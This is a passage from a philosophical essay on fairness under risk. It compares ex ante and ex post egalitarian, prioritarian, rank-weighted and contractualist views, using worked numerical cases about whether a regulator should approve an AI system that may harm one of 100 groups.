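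Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove a clear gap on a line and a very small one on a plane, although the true gap on a plane could be larger. The gap disappears as the number of dimensions grows, because lotteries stop helping with either aim. These results depend on the need to prevent people from lying about their addresses. If the addresses were known, the centre of the smallest circle containing everyone would be the best site for both aims. Case A has no such compromise, because the only options are to hold back or to release.

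### Approving what is worse in every state

The main problem with the ex ante view is that it violates dominance. Fleurbaey gives the example of an impending climate change that will either benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution of well-being ends up much worse than if the climate had stayed the same. Yet if nobody's expected well-being falls, the change counts as harmless under ex ante egalitarianism.

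Ex ante leximin can even favour the change. Suppose both regions would be at 50 without it, and that with it one region would be at 92 and the other at 10, with equal probability. The change then raises each region's expected level from 50 to 51. Leximin applied to the outcomes themselves ranks 50 and 50 above 92 and 10, whichever region ends up at 10.

A comment on the online post *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* gives an example in which the total falls as well. Two people each have a well-being of 100. One option gives the first person another 100 for certain. The other is a lottery with a 40% chance of giving 50 to the first person, a 40% chance of giving 50 to the second, and a 20% chance of giving nothing to either. The first option gives them expected well-being of 200 and 100, and the lottery gives them 120 each, so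 ex ante leximin picks the lottery. However the lottery turns out, the worse-off person ends up with 100, the same as under the first option, and the better-off person ends up with at least 50 less than under the first option.

Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who shares the decision-maker's ranking of outcomes and knows the true state. A sensible decision-maker would follow this adviser. If one option has the better outcome in every state, the decision-maker can work out the advice without knowing the state. In case A, an adviser who ranks outcomes by leximin would advise holding back, whichever group was going to be harmed.

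Defenders of the ex ante view can reply that a list of final levels describes an outcome incompletely, because losing after a fair chance may be better than losing without one. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, develop this idea by letting the value of an outcome depend on what could have happened instead. Dominance then rules out much less, but they find that the basic dilemma remains for anyone who also wants to judge a policy without considering people it does not affect.

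The reply works well for Diamond's coin. One person gets 4 and another gets 0 with or without the toss, so even a small value for having had a chance is enough to favour tossing the coin. In Case A, that value would have to be far larger. Leximin would rank the outcome of release above holding back only if having had a 99% chance of reaching 60 were worth at least 40 units to the group that ended up at 10.

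### Changing course once the loser is known

The ex ante view can also lead a regulator to reverse its own decision. Suppose a regulator applies ex ante leximin to case A and approves the release because every group expects 59.5. The harm builds up slowly, and after a month monitoring shows which group is suffering it. Withdrawing the system would prevent the rest of the harm, but it would also end the benefits and cause some disruption, leaving every group at 49.

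The regulator now applies the rule again. Continuing would leave the identified group at 10, while withdrawal would leave everyone at 49, so the regulator withdraws the system. It would do the same whichever group was the victim, so every group ends up at 49. Each would have had 50 without the release, and an expected 59.5 from a release that nobody halted. A regulator who foresaw this would compare 49 with 50 and refuse to approve the release. Ex ante leximin would then give the same veto as ex post leximin.

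Before the release, every group also has higher expected well-being without monitoring, so the view has the awkward implication that we should not monitor. Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, takes the opposite view for risks where one person's loss is another's gain. Otsuka accepts that expected well-being can justify a choice when we have nothing else to go on, but holds that we should find out more where we can.

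Withdrawal causes no such conflict in cases B and C. If the regulator plans from the start to withdraw the system whenever harm appears, the lowest expectation at a 1% risk is 0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 49 = 59.89, which is better than 59.5. The conflict arises in case A because everyone already knew that someone would be harmed, and monitoring reveals only who it will be.

Epstein and Segal reply that chances people have already had should still count. If Ann wins the toss, she and Bob no longer have equal claims, so there is no reason to toss the coin again. Their formula does this by changing people's weights as events unfold, so that those who would have done better had chance gone the other way now count for less.

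In one of their examples, two people toss a coin for a unit of health worth 10 to the winner. The original plan also gives each of them one unit of money, worth 2, and a second unit would be worth only 1 more. After the toss, a planner who maximises the product of their utilities would give both units of money to the loser, because the product would be 10 × 3 = 30, compared with 12 × 2 = 24 if the money were split equally. With the updated weights, the planner keeps the original equal split, and the loser gets no extra help because they had a fair chance of winning.

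Under the same approach, the regulator should keep the AI system running in case A, even after learning that group 1 will fall to 10. Judged from before the release, a plan to withdraw the system only if group 1 turns out to be the victim raises group 1's expectation to 59.89 but lowers every other group's to 59.39. Ex ante leximin ranks never withdrawing above this plan because it gives every group an expectation of 59.5.

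This makes the view consistent over time. It seems right for Diamond's coin, because taking the prize from Ann after the toss would only replace one loser with another. In case A, however, withdrawal would raise the worst-off group from 10 to 49, so on this view the regulator must let past chances override a large, preventable harm. Fleurbaey and his co-authors accept that Epstein and Segal's approach can deal with inconsistency over time, but consider the violation of dominance more serious.

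The reply also requires a date from which to count people's chances, and Epstein and Segal leave that date open. They are willing to count natural luck. For example, if organ transplants were free and safe, they would not want society to hold a lottery to decide who must swap a healthy organ for a failing one, because falling ill was already a matter of chance. But if chances count from before birth, everyone in case C once had a 1% chance of belonging to the exposed group. At p = 30%, each person's expectation is then 0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 45 = 59.85, and ex ante leximin no longer protects the known group.

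Assessing people's chances at the moment of release avoids this result, since the exposed group in case C is already known by then and the victim in case A is not. But the outcome then depends on the order of events. The rule forbids the release if a test identifies the victim in case A the day before, but requires the system to stay in use if the same test takes place a day later. A developer who wanted approval would have a reason to release first and test afterwards.

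## The view that fairness concerns how people end up

A regulator who judges a release by its final outcomes need not choose a date from which to count people's chances, but may refuse a release that everyone would choose for themselves. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, defend such refusals with a hypothetical medical case.

Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, can see perfectly but will soon go blind. A stranger, Teresa, owns a resource that can make either of two medicines, and she must give both children the same one. The egalitarian medicine leaves both with a considerable impairment, unable to recognise a friend across the street. The risky medicine leaves one child with excellent sight and the other with a severe impairment, close to blindness. Each child is equally likely to be the one with excellent sight. Full sight has a utility of 1,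 the considerable impairment 0.8 and the severe impairment 0.65.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each child, egalitarian medicine | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Adam, risky medicine | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Bill, risky medicine | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

Ex ante Pareto favours the risky medicine. The utilities reflect what a rational guardian would choose when considering only one child's interests, so such a guardian would accept the gamble for each child.

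Now suppose a third medicine would certainly give Adam full sight and leave Bill severely impaired. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa should prefer the egalitarian medicine to this one, although total well-being would fall from 1.65 to 1.6. This preference requires giving only modest priority to the worse off. Bill would gain 0.15 and Adam would lose 0.2, so a unit of well-being has to matter just over a third more when it goes to Bill.

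### Deciding as if fully informed

Teresa could defend choosing the risky medicine by telling each child that she did the best she could for him, given what she knew. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian's agreement matters only because the guardian represents the child's interests, and a guardian who knew the outcome would represent them better. If Teresa knew that Bill would be the loser, she could not justify the choice to him by saying that his guardian, who did not know, had thought it a fair gamble. If she did not know who would lose but could easily find out, she should do so.

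In the original case she cannot find out which state holds, but she can work out what she would choose if she knew. She would choose the egalitarian medicine in either state, for Bill's sake in state 1 and for Adam's in state 2. Under Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle of full information, if you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, you should rank them that way now. This principle is a form of dominance, and here it conflicts with ex ante Pareto.

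The same reasoning gives the strongest case for the veto in case A. Suppose a regulator would refuse the release if it knew which group was the victim, whichever group that was. The regulator then already knows that it would refuse if it had full information. All 100 groups consent beforehand, but one consents only because it does not know it is the victim.

The argument is only as strong as the judgement about a known victim, and case A requires a much more demanding judgement than the children's case. The victim loses 40, while the other groups gain a total of 990. The regulator should therefore refuse only if a unit of well-being matters more than 24.75 times as much to the victim as to the others. Someone can side with Bill and still approve the release. The cases also differ because Teresa helps both children, whereas the release leaves one group worse off than before.

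### What unanimous agreement is worth

*Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) brings a similar argument to law and economics. It begins with a decision-maker who must decide whether to encourage a new technology that will benefit most people and kill a few, such as the car or a vaccine that occasionally causes a fatal reaction. In the paper's main example, one policy gives 900 units of well-being to either Janet or John, with equal probability, and another gives them 400 each. The first policy gives each person an expected well-being of 450, but a planner who cares enough about equality will choose the second.

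Adler and Sanchirico point out that the Pareto principle can apply to prospects or to outcomes. The gamble improves both people's prospects but never both their outcomes, because one of them always ends up with 0 instead of 400. The planner who chooses 400 each therefore never passes up an outcome better for everyone. The same is true of a veto in case A, since in every state one group is better off without the release.

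The planner and the public disagree because each person considers only their own well-being, while the planner also considers how well-being is distributed. Adler and Sanchirico see no reason for the planner to give up that concern just because people who don't consider distribution all agree. This is a good answer for someone who already cares about unequal outcomes, but it gives nobody else a reason to care about them.

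They also object that defenders of the ex ante view apply the sure-thing principle, a version of the independence axiom, to individuals but not to society. To show the problem this can cause, they imagine a planner who tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets 100 units, and who can give up one unit to toss again. The planner's score is the total minus half the gap between what the two people can expect to receive. After each toss, giving everything to the winner scores half of the remaining units, while tossing again equalises the two people's prospects and scores all but one of those units. The planner therefore keeps tossing until only two units remain. Epstein and Segal's proposal to keep counting past chances would avoid this, so the example mainly counts against ex ante views that ignore past chances.

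Compensation can weaken the case for a veto. Adler and Sanchirico find that the conflict disappears if well-being can be moved freely between people and between states, but in practice some is lost in the transfer. In case A, the other groups have 990 units of gains to share and the victim needs 40 to get back to 50, so compensation would remove the case for a veto even if only about 5% of what they gave up reached the victim. The veto therefore matters most for harms that money cannot repair, such as death.

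Private insurance may not help either, because people who maximise their expected well-being buy insurance that pays out when money would do them the most good. If a serious illness left someone less able to enjoy money, they might sensibly choose to have less of it when ill, which would make the worst outcome worse.

### Where the argument applies

The principle of full information does not settle the choice if the best option depends on the state. If only Adam needed treatment and Teresa knew the state, she would choose the risky medicine in state 1 and the egalitarian medicine in state 2. She cannot know the state in advance, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not object to her following his expected interests. The same applies when everyone shares one fate, as in case B.

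The principle of full information also does not settle the case where each of the 100 groups runs an independent 1% risk, because there is a 37% chance that no group is harmed and the release is better for everyone. Ex post leximin still rules out this release, so it needs some support beyond that principle. Strictly speaking, the principle does not cover a product that is almost certain to kill someone among 100 million users, because there is a tiny chance that it will kill nobody.

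Adam and Bill are children in Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's example so that respect for adults' choices does not complicate the case. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve tentatively extend their conclusion to adults, arguing that autonomy gives people a say only over choices they have a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. A company that withholds its own AI system is in a similar position to Teresa. This argument is weaker when a regulator stops a willing company from supplying willing adults.

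Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's main real-world example is breast cancer screening. In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. According to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, the recommendation gave every woman slightly better prospects but also led to more early deaths from undiagnosed cancer.

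Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that a doctor acting on a woman's behalf should not recommend the tests if they are worse for her in expectation. But public officials are also responsible for distributing health fairly. Suppose officials could take resources from services that gave every woman a modest benefit and use them to reduce false positives, so that screening was no longer a burden on balance. This might lower every woman's expected well-being compared with no routine screening, yet prevent many early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think officials could then have reason to choose this policy, contrary to ex ante Pareto.

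### Combining good and bad outcomes

When the final distribution is uncertain, an ex post rule must weigh good states against bad ones. Fleurbaey shows that dominance and two limited versions of the Pareto principle largely determine how to do this. Under the first version, when there is no risk, an outcome that is better for everyone is better. Under the second, if everyone is certain to end up equally well off, the prospect with the higher expected well-being is better, because the whole population is then like one person taking a gamble.

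The proof starts by finding, for each unequal outcome, the equally-distributed equivalent, which is the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. By dominance, we can replace the outcome in each state with its equivalent. Everyone then has the same well-being in each state, so the second Pareto principle implies that we should choose the prospect whose equivalent has the highest expected value.

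Suppose we rank outcomes by adding up the square roots of well-being, as the mild prioritarian did. Having 99 groups at 60 and one at 10 is then as good as having every group at about 59.3, the square of the average square root. Release is worth 59.3 in case A and 59.5 in case B, compared with 50 for holding back. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is worse than one that may kill nobody, if the expected number of deaths is the same. Some people feel the opposite because a shared catastrophe could threaten future generations, but Fleurbaey replies that those generations should then be counted among the people at risk.

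Ordinary ex post prioritarianism takes the expected sum of the square roots without first converting to an equivalent level, which is why it went against Cathy's expected interests. It is just as overcautious when a whole population shares one fate. Suppose the probability of harm in case B were 17% instead of 1%. Each group would expect 51.5 from the release and so accept it, and no inequality could result. But the expected square root would be about 6.97 with release and 7.07 without it, so the ordinary prioritarian would refuse. With these figures, each group would accept a risk of up to 20%, but the prioritarian would accept only about 14.7%.

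This happens because taking square roots gives priority to bad states as well as to badly off people. *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie, 2023) illustrates the problem with a case from the philosopher Toby Ord. One option gives two people 36 and 49 for certain. The other gives them either 4 each or 100 each, with equal probability. The gamble guarantees equality and gives each person an expected 52. Yet the expected sum of square roots is 12 for the gamble and 13 for the certain option, so the ordinary prioritarian prefers the certain option, even though it is less equal and worse for each person in expectation.

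Using equally-distributed equivalents reverses the verdict, since the gamble then scores 52 and the certain option 42.25. Alexandrie concludes that Ord's case is a reason for prioritarians to adopt this version of their view rather than abandon it. Adler and Sanchirico suggest that some prioritarians may instead accept the extra caution as justified paternalism. They also note that rules that weight people by rank avoid the problem, because these rules reduce to expected well-being when everyone is equally well off.

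### How much weight the worst-off need

Fleurbaey derives two kinds of rank-based rules by extending the Pareto principle to every prospect in which no two people swap ranks between states. Impartiality lets us sort the people in each state from worst-off to best-off without changing how good the outcome is. Nobody swaps ranks in the sorted prospect, so only the expected well-being of each rank matters.

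A further axiom, Hammond Equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond, determines how to compare the ranks. Under this axiom, if one person is better off than another in every state, narrowing the gap between them in every state never makes things worse, however much the better-off person loses and however little the other gains. Ex post leximin is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with dominance, impartiality and the extended Pareto principle.

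Anyone who finds Hammond Equity too extreme can replace it with continuity, which here means that tiny changes in well-being cannot abruptly reverse a ranking. This gives the generalised Gini rules, which multiply the expected level of well-being at each rank by a fixed positive weight and add up the results. Inequality-averse rules give larger weights to lower ranks. The worst-off person can count for far more than anyone else, but a large enough benefit to others can always outweigh that person's loss.

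In case A, let w be the worst-off group's share of the total weight. Release is worth (1 − w) × 60 + w × 10 = 60 − 50w, so it beats holding back if w is below 20%. With equal weights, w would be 1%. At the 20% threshold, the worst-off group counts 24.75 times as much as the average of the others.

That threshold is high. The standard Gini rule multiplies average well-being by one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. It gives the worst-off of 100 groups a weight of just under 2%, so release is worth about 59 and easily passes. If weights fell by a constant percentage from each group to the next better-off one, that percentage would have to be 20% for the worst-off group to reach a 20% share, and the bottom 20 groups would then have about 99% of the total weight. The veto in case A therefore requires something close to absolute priority, or a large extra weight reserved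 for the very worst-off.

### A risk that affects only some people

The strongest objection to ex post rules comes from Fleurbaey himself. Suppose there are 100 groups, all at 50, and an AI system would affect only group 1, raising it to 60 with probability 99% and lowering it to 10 with probability 1%. Everyone in group 1 would get the same outcome, with an expected value of 59.5, so they all want the system, and nobody else would be worse off.

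Ex post leximin rejects this release. If the system works, group 1 rises to the top rank and the bottom rank stays at 50. If the system fails, the bottom rank falls to 10. The bottom rank's expected well-being is therefore 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 10 = 49.6, which is below 50. The rule would accept the release if the other groups were all at 70, or all at 5, so its verdict depends on the well-being of people whom the decision does not affect.

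Gini rules have the same problem. The standard Gini rule approved case A comfortably, but it values this release at about 49.993 and rejects it, because it gives the best-off group only 1/199 of the weight of the worst-off. This veto is harder to defend than the one in case A, because it does not protect a future victim from a gamble that benefits other people.

Fleurbaey shows that a simple principle for such cases rules out inequality aversion. When a risk affects only part of the population, those affected share one fate, and everyone else's position is certain, the principle ranks options by the expected well-being of those affected. His example compares three options, shown here with specific numbers.

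| | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles alone | 4.1, 2 | 0.1, 2 |
| Nobody gambles | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both share a gamble | 2.9, 2.9 | 0.9, 0.9 |

Ann expects 2.1 from gambling alone, so the principle ranks her gamble above not gambling. Both people expect only 1.9 from the shared gamble, so the principle ranks it below not gambling. Ann's gamble must therefore be better than the shared one. But however the coin lands, the shared gamble gives an equal outcome with a total only 0.3 lower. Someone sufficiently averse to inequality will prefer the shared gamble in both states, so by dominance it is at least as good overall, which contradicts the earlier ranking. For someone less averse to inequality, the same contradiction arises if the numbers are closer to 4, 0, 3 and 1.

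Fleurbaey proves that dominance and this principle together lead to weighted utilitarianism, which ranks prospects by a weighted sum of people's expected well-being. The result needs much weaker assumptions than Harsanyi's theorem. It does not require society to follow expected-utility theory, and it applies the Pareto principle only to groups whose members share the same fate.

One of his replies is that the unaffected people do provide relevant information. Someone judging Ann's gamble knows that she will be the better-off person if she wins and the worse-off person if she loses, whereas Ann considers only the size of her own gain or loss. This explains why an inequality-averse rule gives the verdict it does, but it is a weak reason to deny group 1 a system that affects nobody else.

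Another reply is that in real life the only people who face no risk are the dead. Under a rule that includes them, the living would have to avoid risks that could leave them worse off than their ancestors, which resembles familiar ideas about sustainability. We could leave the dead out instead, but then the ranking of policies would depend on when we made it. Fleurbaey doubts that this would cause much inconsistency in practice.

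He also distinguishes ranking outcomes from deciding to prohibit something. Preventing people from taking a risk they want can make them worse off. An ex post rule can count that harm, so it may rank what Fleurbaey calls "happy risk taking" above "miserable equality". This reply would help group 1 only if a ban left it below 50.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2012), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, look for rules that are based on equally-distributed equivalents and can ignore the well-being of the dead. They find only utilitarianism and a special multiplicative rule. The multiplicative rule allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if people's well-being stays within certain limits.

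### Counting a fair chance as part of the outcome

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open whether an ex post rule should count people's earlier chances as part of the outcome. What they call the prophylactic view holds that lotteries are fair because they prevent favouritism, so Teresa gains nothing by using one if everyone already knows she is impartial. The distributive view holds that an equal chance is valuable in itself, and that a child who lost after having a fair chance has less to complain about.

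If the distributive view is correct, Teresa should compare equal impairment with a fuller description of the alternative, in which one child is severely impaired but had an even chance of full sight. The principle of full information still applies, but it now supports whichever outcome she thinks better. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve add that having had the chance does not improve the child's well-being, even if it makes the result less unfair.

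Chances also differ in how much they contribute to fairness. Adler and Sanchirico use an example based on the philosopher John Broome's work, in which a planner can give a prize to the shorter of two people or to whoever turns out to have less Jewish ancestry. Nobody yet knows either person's ancestry, so the second policy gives them equal chances, but it is no fairer than the first. In case A, the chances are equal only because nobody knows which group the system will harm, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that such chances may contribute less to fairness than objective ones.

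Fleurbaey and colleagues give an example of a rule that combines chances with outcomes. It replaces a person's final well-being with λ times the level they reach plus (1 − λ) times the level they expected, where λ is between 0 and 1. If ex post leximin uses these adjusted levels in case A, the victim's level is 10λ + 59.5(1 − λ) = 59.5 − 49.5λ. Release is then better than holding back only if λ is below about 0.19, which means the expected level must have more than 80% of the weight.

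With λ at 10%, this rule approves case A but still rejects the certain ruin of a known group. It does this by treating a group that has fallen to 10 as if it were at 54.55.

The general results are less encouraging. Fleurbaey and his colleagues note that averaging an ex ante score and an ex post score usually violates both ex ante Pareto and dominance. They look for rules that satisfy dominance and can ignore people who face no risk and are unaffected by the decision. One family of rules adds up a score for each person in each state. If such a rule also follows individuals' own assessments whenever everyone shares the same fate, it cannot give weight to unequal outcomes. An exponential rule can account for both chances and outcomes, but it respects individuals' expected well-being only within a limited range. It also lets unaffected people influence its evaluation of a risk that everyone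 else shares equally.

### People with different attitudes to risk

Any ex post rule needs a way to compare how well off people are once the uncertainty is over. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, show that this comparison is difficult even before we consider inequality. They start with three principles: dominance, respect for each person's own ranking of gambles, and disregard for people's attitudes to risk when comparing situations that involve no risk.

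No ranking can satisfy all three. Once the outcome is known, there is no risk left, so a person's attitude to risk should not affect how well off they are. If that attitude makes no difference in any state, dominance implies that it makes none beforehand either. But then we cannot respect the preferences of both cautious and adventurous people when they rank the same gambles differently.

Suppose a cautious person has an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000, and someone indifferent to risk has an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000. If the cautious person's utility is the square root of income, their gamble is worth as much to them as a certain 22,500, while the other person's is worth 23,000. By this measure, the cautious person is worse off before the outcome is known, even though they will have the higher income in either state.

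Fleurbaey and Zuber see giving up dominance as the least attractive solution. One alternative is to treat risk aversion as a burden that makes people worse off even when things turn out well. The other is to use a common measure of well-being, which may override people's own attitudes to risk. The conflict also arises for whole societies, even if the Pareto principle applies only when everyone shares the same fate.

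The choice of measure can also determine how much priority the worst-off receive. *Fair management of social risk* (2017) considers societies that follow expected-utility theory but ignore risk attitudes when ranking final outcomes. A weak Pareto principle then leads to a variant of Harsanyi's theorem, while a stronger one leads to maximin. In *Universal social welfare orderings and risk* (2025), Fleurbaey and Zuber again find that we can use expected equally-distributed equivalents if we give up ex ante Pareto. A regulator using such a rule for an AI release would still have to decide whether two groups with the same final losses are equally badly off when one is more risk-averse.

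## Justifying a risk to each person who bears it

The rules considered so far rank whole distributions of chances or outcomes. Contractualism instead compares the objections that individuals could make. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed this theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his test, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject.

People who apply Scanlon's test know who they are, unlike those in Rawls's original position. Anyone who would bear a burden under a principle may object to it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that a reasonable person withdraws the objection if every alternative would burden someone else more. People may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot combine to outweigh a large one. In one of Scanlon's examples, a worker called Jones is suffering painful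 electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but no single viewer's annoyance compares with Jones's pain, so the broadcast must stop.

This test compares how much each of the 100 groups would lose under either choice, whereas leximin compares how well off each would end up. Suppose release were certain to lower one known group from 50 to 10 and raise each of the others by 10. That group could reject the release, however many others stood to gain, because its loss of 40 exceeds the 10 that each of them would otherwise forgo. It could also reject the release if it fell from 100 to 65, although leximin would then favour release because everyone else would rise from 50 to 60. These figures simplify the test, since Scanlon also allows objections that have nothing to do with well-being.

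### Complaints discounted by probability

Ex ante contractualists let people object on the basis of their prospects, so a complaint weakens as the harm becomes less likely. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, recommends this version because objections based on actual outcomes would make most public policy hard to justify. In one of his examples, exempting ambulances from traffic rules slightly raises everyone's risk of a fatal accident, but each person may one day need to reach a hospital quickly.

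The philosopher Johann Frick defends a similar view with a vaccination case. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) works through the case with numbers. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Vaccine 3 gives 999,000 children full health, but the other 1,000 will die, and doctors already know who they are.

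If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's expected value is 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2. Frick therefore prefers Vaccine 2. He ranks Vaccine 3 last, although it leads to about as many deaths as Vaccine 2, because each named child has an undiscounted complaint against it. He argues that if only one child were ill, we would choose Vaccine 2 for that child's sake, and that adding more children in the same position, even a million, gives us no reason to change our minds.

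In case A, every group expects to gain 9.5 from release, so none has a complaint on balance. In case C at p = 30%, the known group expects to lose 5 from release, but each of the others would lose 10 if release were held back. A contractualist who compares only these expected losses would permit release at any p below 40%, whereas under ex ante leximin the limit is 20%.

Morgan-Knapp's *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (2015) protects known losers more strongly, allowing a risky activity only if it lowers nobody's expected well-being. This also puts the limit at 20% unless the winners share their gains. Cases with known losers matter because few real policies resemble Frick's first two vaccines in giving everyone the same prospects. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* makes the related objection that ex ante contractualism works only for a small set of stylised cases.

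*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes a difficulty about identified victims that Frick himself raised. Gareth, a miner, will die unless a mining company spends all its safety money on rescuing him. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. None of them has a complaint as strong as Gareth's, so contractualism implies that the company should rescue him. It implies the same if there are a million other miners, even though about 20,000 more of them would then die. Frick concedes that contractualism must then be combined with a separate concern for people's well-being. Otherwise one identified patient whom an AI system could save would outweigh thousands of unidentified people whom its release would kill.

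The ex ante view also seems to permit harmful policies. Before anyone is chosen, a policy of forcing a few random people to undergo dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects. Frick replies that each step of a policy must be justifiable to each person at the time of that step. Once the subjects have been chosen, the experimenters could not justify the experiments to them.

This requirement also affects the earlier version of case A in which monitoring reveals the victim after a month. The victim would then lose 39 units if the system kept running, while each other group would lose 11 if it were withdrawn, so the regulator would have to withdraw it. A regulator who foresaw this would refuse the release, as under ex ante leximin.

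Rüger objects that ex ante contractualism can stop protecting a person when the person choosing doesn't know who they are. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes and makes a bystander choose between killing the one in the last box and permanently disfiguring the other 25, whose well-being would fall from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see who is in the last box, contractualism protects that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage expects about 9.62 from the killing and 9.52 from the disfigurement, so the ex ante view favours the killing. With 20 hostages it would favour the disfigurement, although the possible injuries to each person would be the same. The verdict in case A also depends on the number of groups. With only four, one of them certain to be the victim, each would expect 47.5 from release and refuse it.

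### Complaints at full strength

Ex post contractualists base complaints on the harm that somebody will actually suffer. The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz defended this approach in 1998 with the case of an unexploded mine in a field where 100 labourers are about to work. One of them is certain to hit it. The only person who can remove it would catch pneumonia by doing so, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. If we discount the injury by each labourer's 1% chance of suffering it, each labourer's complaint is only a tenth as strong as the rescuer's, and the rescuer may leave the mine in place. Reibetanz thinks this is wrong because we know that someone will be injured, and that person's identity is morally irrelevant.

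On this view, the victim in case A has a complaint of 40 against release, and nobody has a complaint of more than 10 against holding back, so release is forbidden.

It also seems to forbid flying. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) considers ten million people who live under flight paths, never fly, and each have a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris. Someone will almost certainly be hit, and that person will lose more from the accident than any passenger would lose from a ban. Endörfer limits the undiscounted complaint to cases where the chance of at least one victim is close to 100%. Below that, ex post contractualists may discount complaints, though they disagree about how. This makes case C easy to permit at p = 1%, but the verdict at p = 30% is less clear.

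As under ex post leximin, the verdict can depend on the size of the population. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) gives an example in which polluted water will cause every Californian to lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this but give each of the state's 40 million residents an independent one-in-40-million risk of death. The chance of at least one death is about 63% across the state but only about 1% in Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 residents. Each county might therefore justify using the chemical when the state could not, although every resident faces the same choice either way. By this reasoning, a developer could more easily justify a worldwide release by dividing it into many local ones.

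An ex post contractualist could reply that Scanlon's test applies to general principles, and that a principle allowing every county to use the chemical may well lead to a death. This reply closes the loophole but makes the view more restrictive.

### Two intermediate proposals

Suikkanen judges from the ex post viewpoint but adds exposure to risk as a separate ground for complaint. If someone plays Russian roulette on a stranger, the stranger can object to the risk even if the gun does not fire, and to both the risk and the death if it does. In Frick's case, a child who dies after receiving Vaccine 2 can object to the death and to having faced a 0.1% risk of it. A child who receives Vaccine 1 can object to the paralysis and to having been certain to suffer it. If exposure to risk carries enough weight, Vaccine 2 is justifiable.

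In case A, expected loss would need a lot of weight to justify release. Suppose each unit of expected loss counts *k* times as much as a unit of actual loss. The harmed group's complaint against release is then 40 + 0.4*k*, because it lost 40 after facing a 1% risk of that loss. Another group's complaint against holding back is 10 + 10*k*, because it was certain to miss a gain of 10. Release is justifiable only if *k* is above about 3.1. Yet Suikkanen allows that a complaint about a risk may be much weaker than one about the harm itself.

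In case C at p = 30%, the known group faces an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12. If the harm occurs, the group's complaint is 40 + 12*k*, which exceeds 10 + 10*k* whatever the value of *k*. If the harm does not occur, the group's complaint is only 12*k*, and release is justifiable if *k* is below 5. Whether release is justifiable can therefore depend on whether the harm occurs, which nobody knows when making the decision.

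Suikkanen points out that we can choose the weight on risk to match any plausible view about when many smaller harms should outweigh a greater one. This protects the theory from counterexamples, but a regulator can't set the weight without already knowing which view is right.

Under Steuwer's proposal, the right choice depends on whether the victim's fate is already settled. Suppose a government can avert a disaster in only two ways. One will cause a man called Bob Johnson to lose his leg, and the other will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians. If a genetic predisposition determines who would die, that person has a full complaint against the second option, even if nobody can identify them, and the government should sacrifice Bob's leg. If a truly random roulette wheel will pick the victim, each Californian has only a tiny complaint, and the government should save Bob's leg.

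Steuwer supports the distinction with a possibly untrue story about a wartime air base. Pilots there had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would have flown one-way missions with more bombs and less fuel, and the rest would have been spared. Before the draw, each pilot's chance of survival would have been twice as high under this plan, but the base rejected it. Steuwer attributes the rejection to the fact that commanders would have had to send pilots to certain death.

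Case A does not specify why the victim is unknown. If the AI system is bound to fail on equipment that only one group uses, that group is certain to be harmed, and its complaint of 40 blocks the release. If later chance events determine the victim, such as whom an attacker targets, each group has a 1% risk and the release is justifiable. In case C at p = 30%, if the 30% is a genuine chance, the known group's expected loss of 5 is smaller than the gain of 10 that each of the others would miss without the release.

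Rüger doubts that genuine chances exist and agrees with Frick that they would make no moral difference. Steuwer replies that even if physics is deterministic, events can be matters of chance at the level of human action. A person can choose to toss a coin but cannot choose the exact force that makes it land heads. Even so, a developer that does not understand its model's failures may not know which version of case A it faces.

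### Consent nobody gave

Steuwer accepts Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument about full information only where the victim's fate is already settled. In case A, a doomed group's hypothetical consent to the release has no weight because it depends on the group not knowing its fate. But a group facing a genuine chance of harm could know everything about itself and still accept the gamble, so its hypothetical consent counts.

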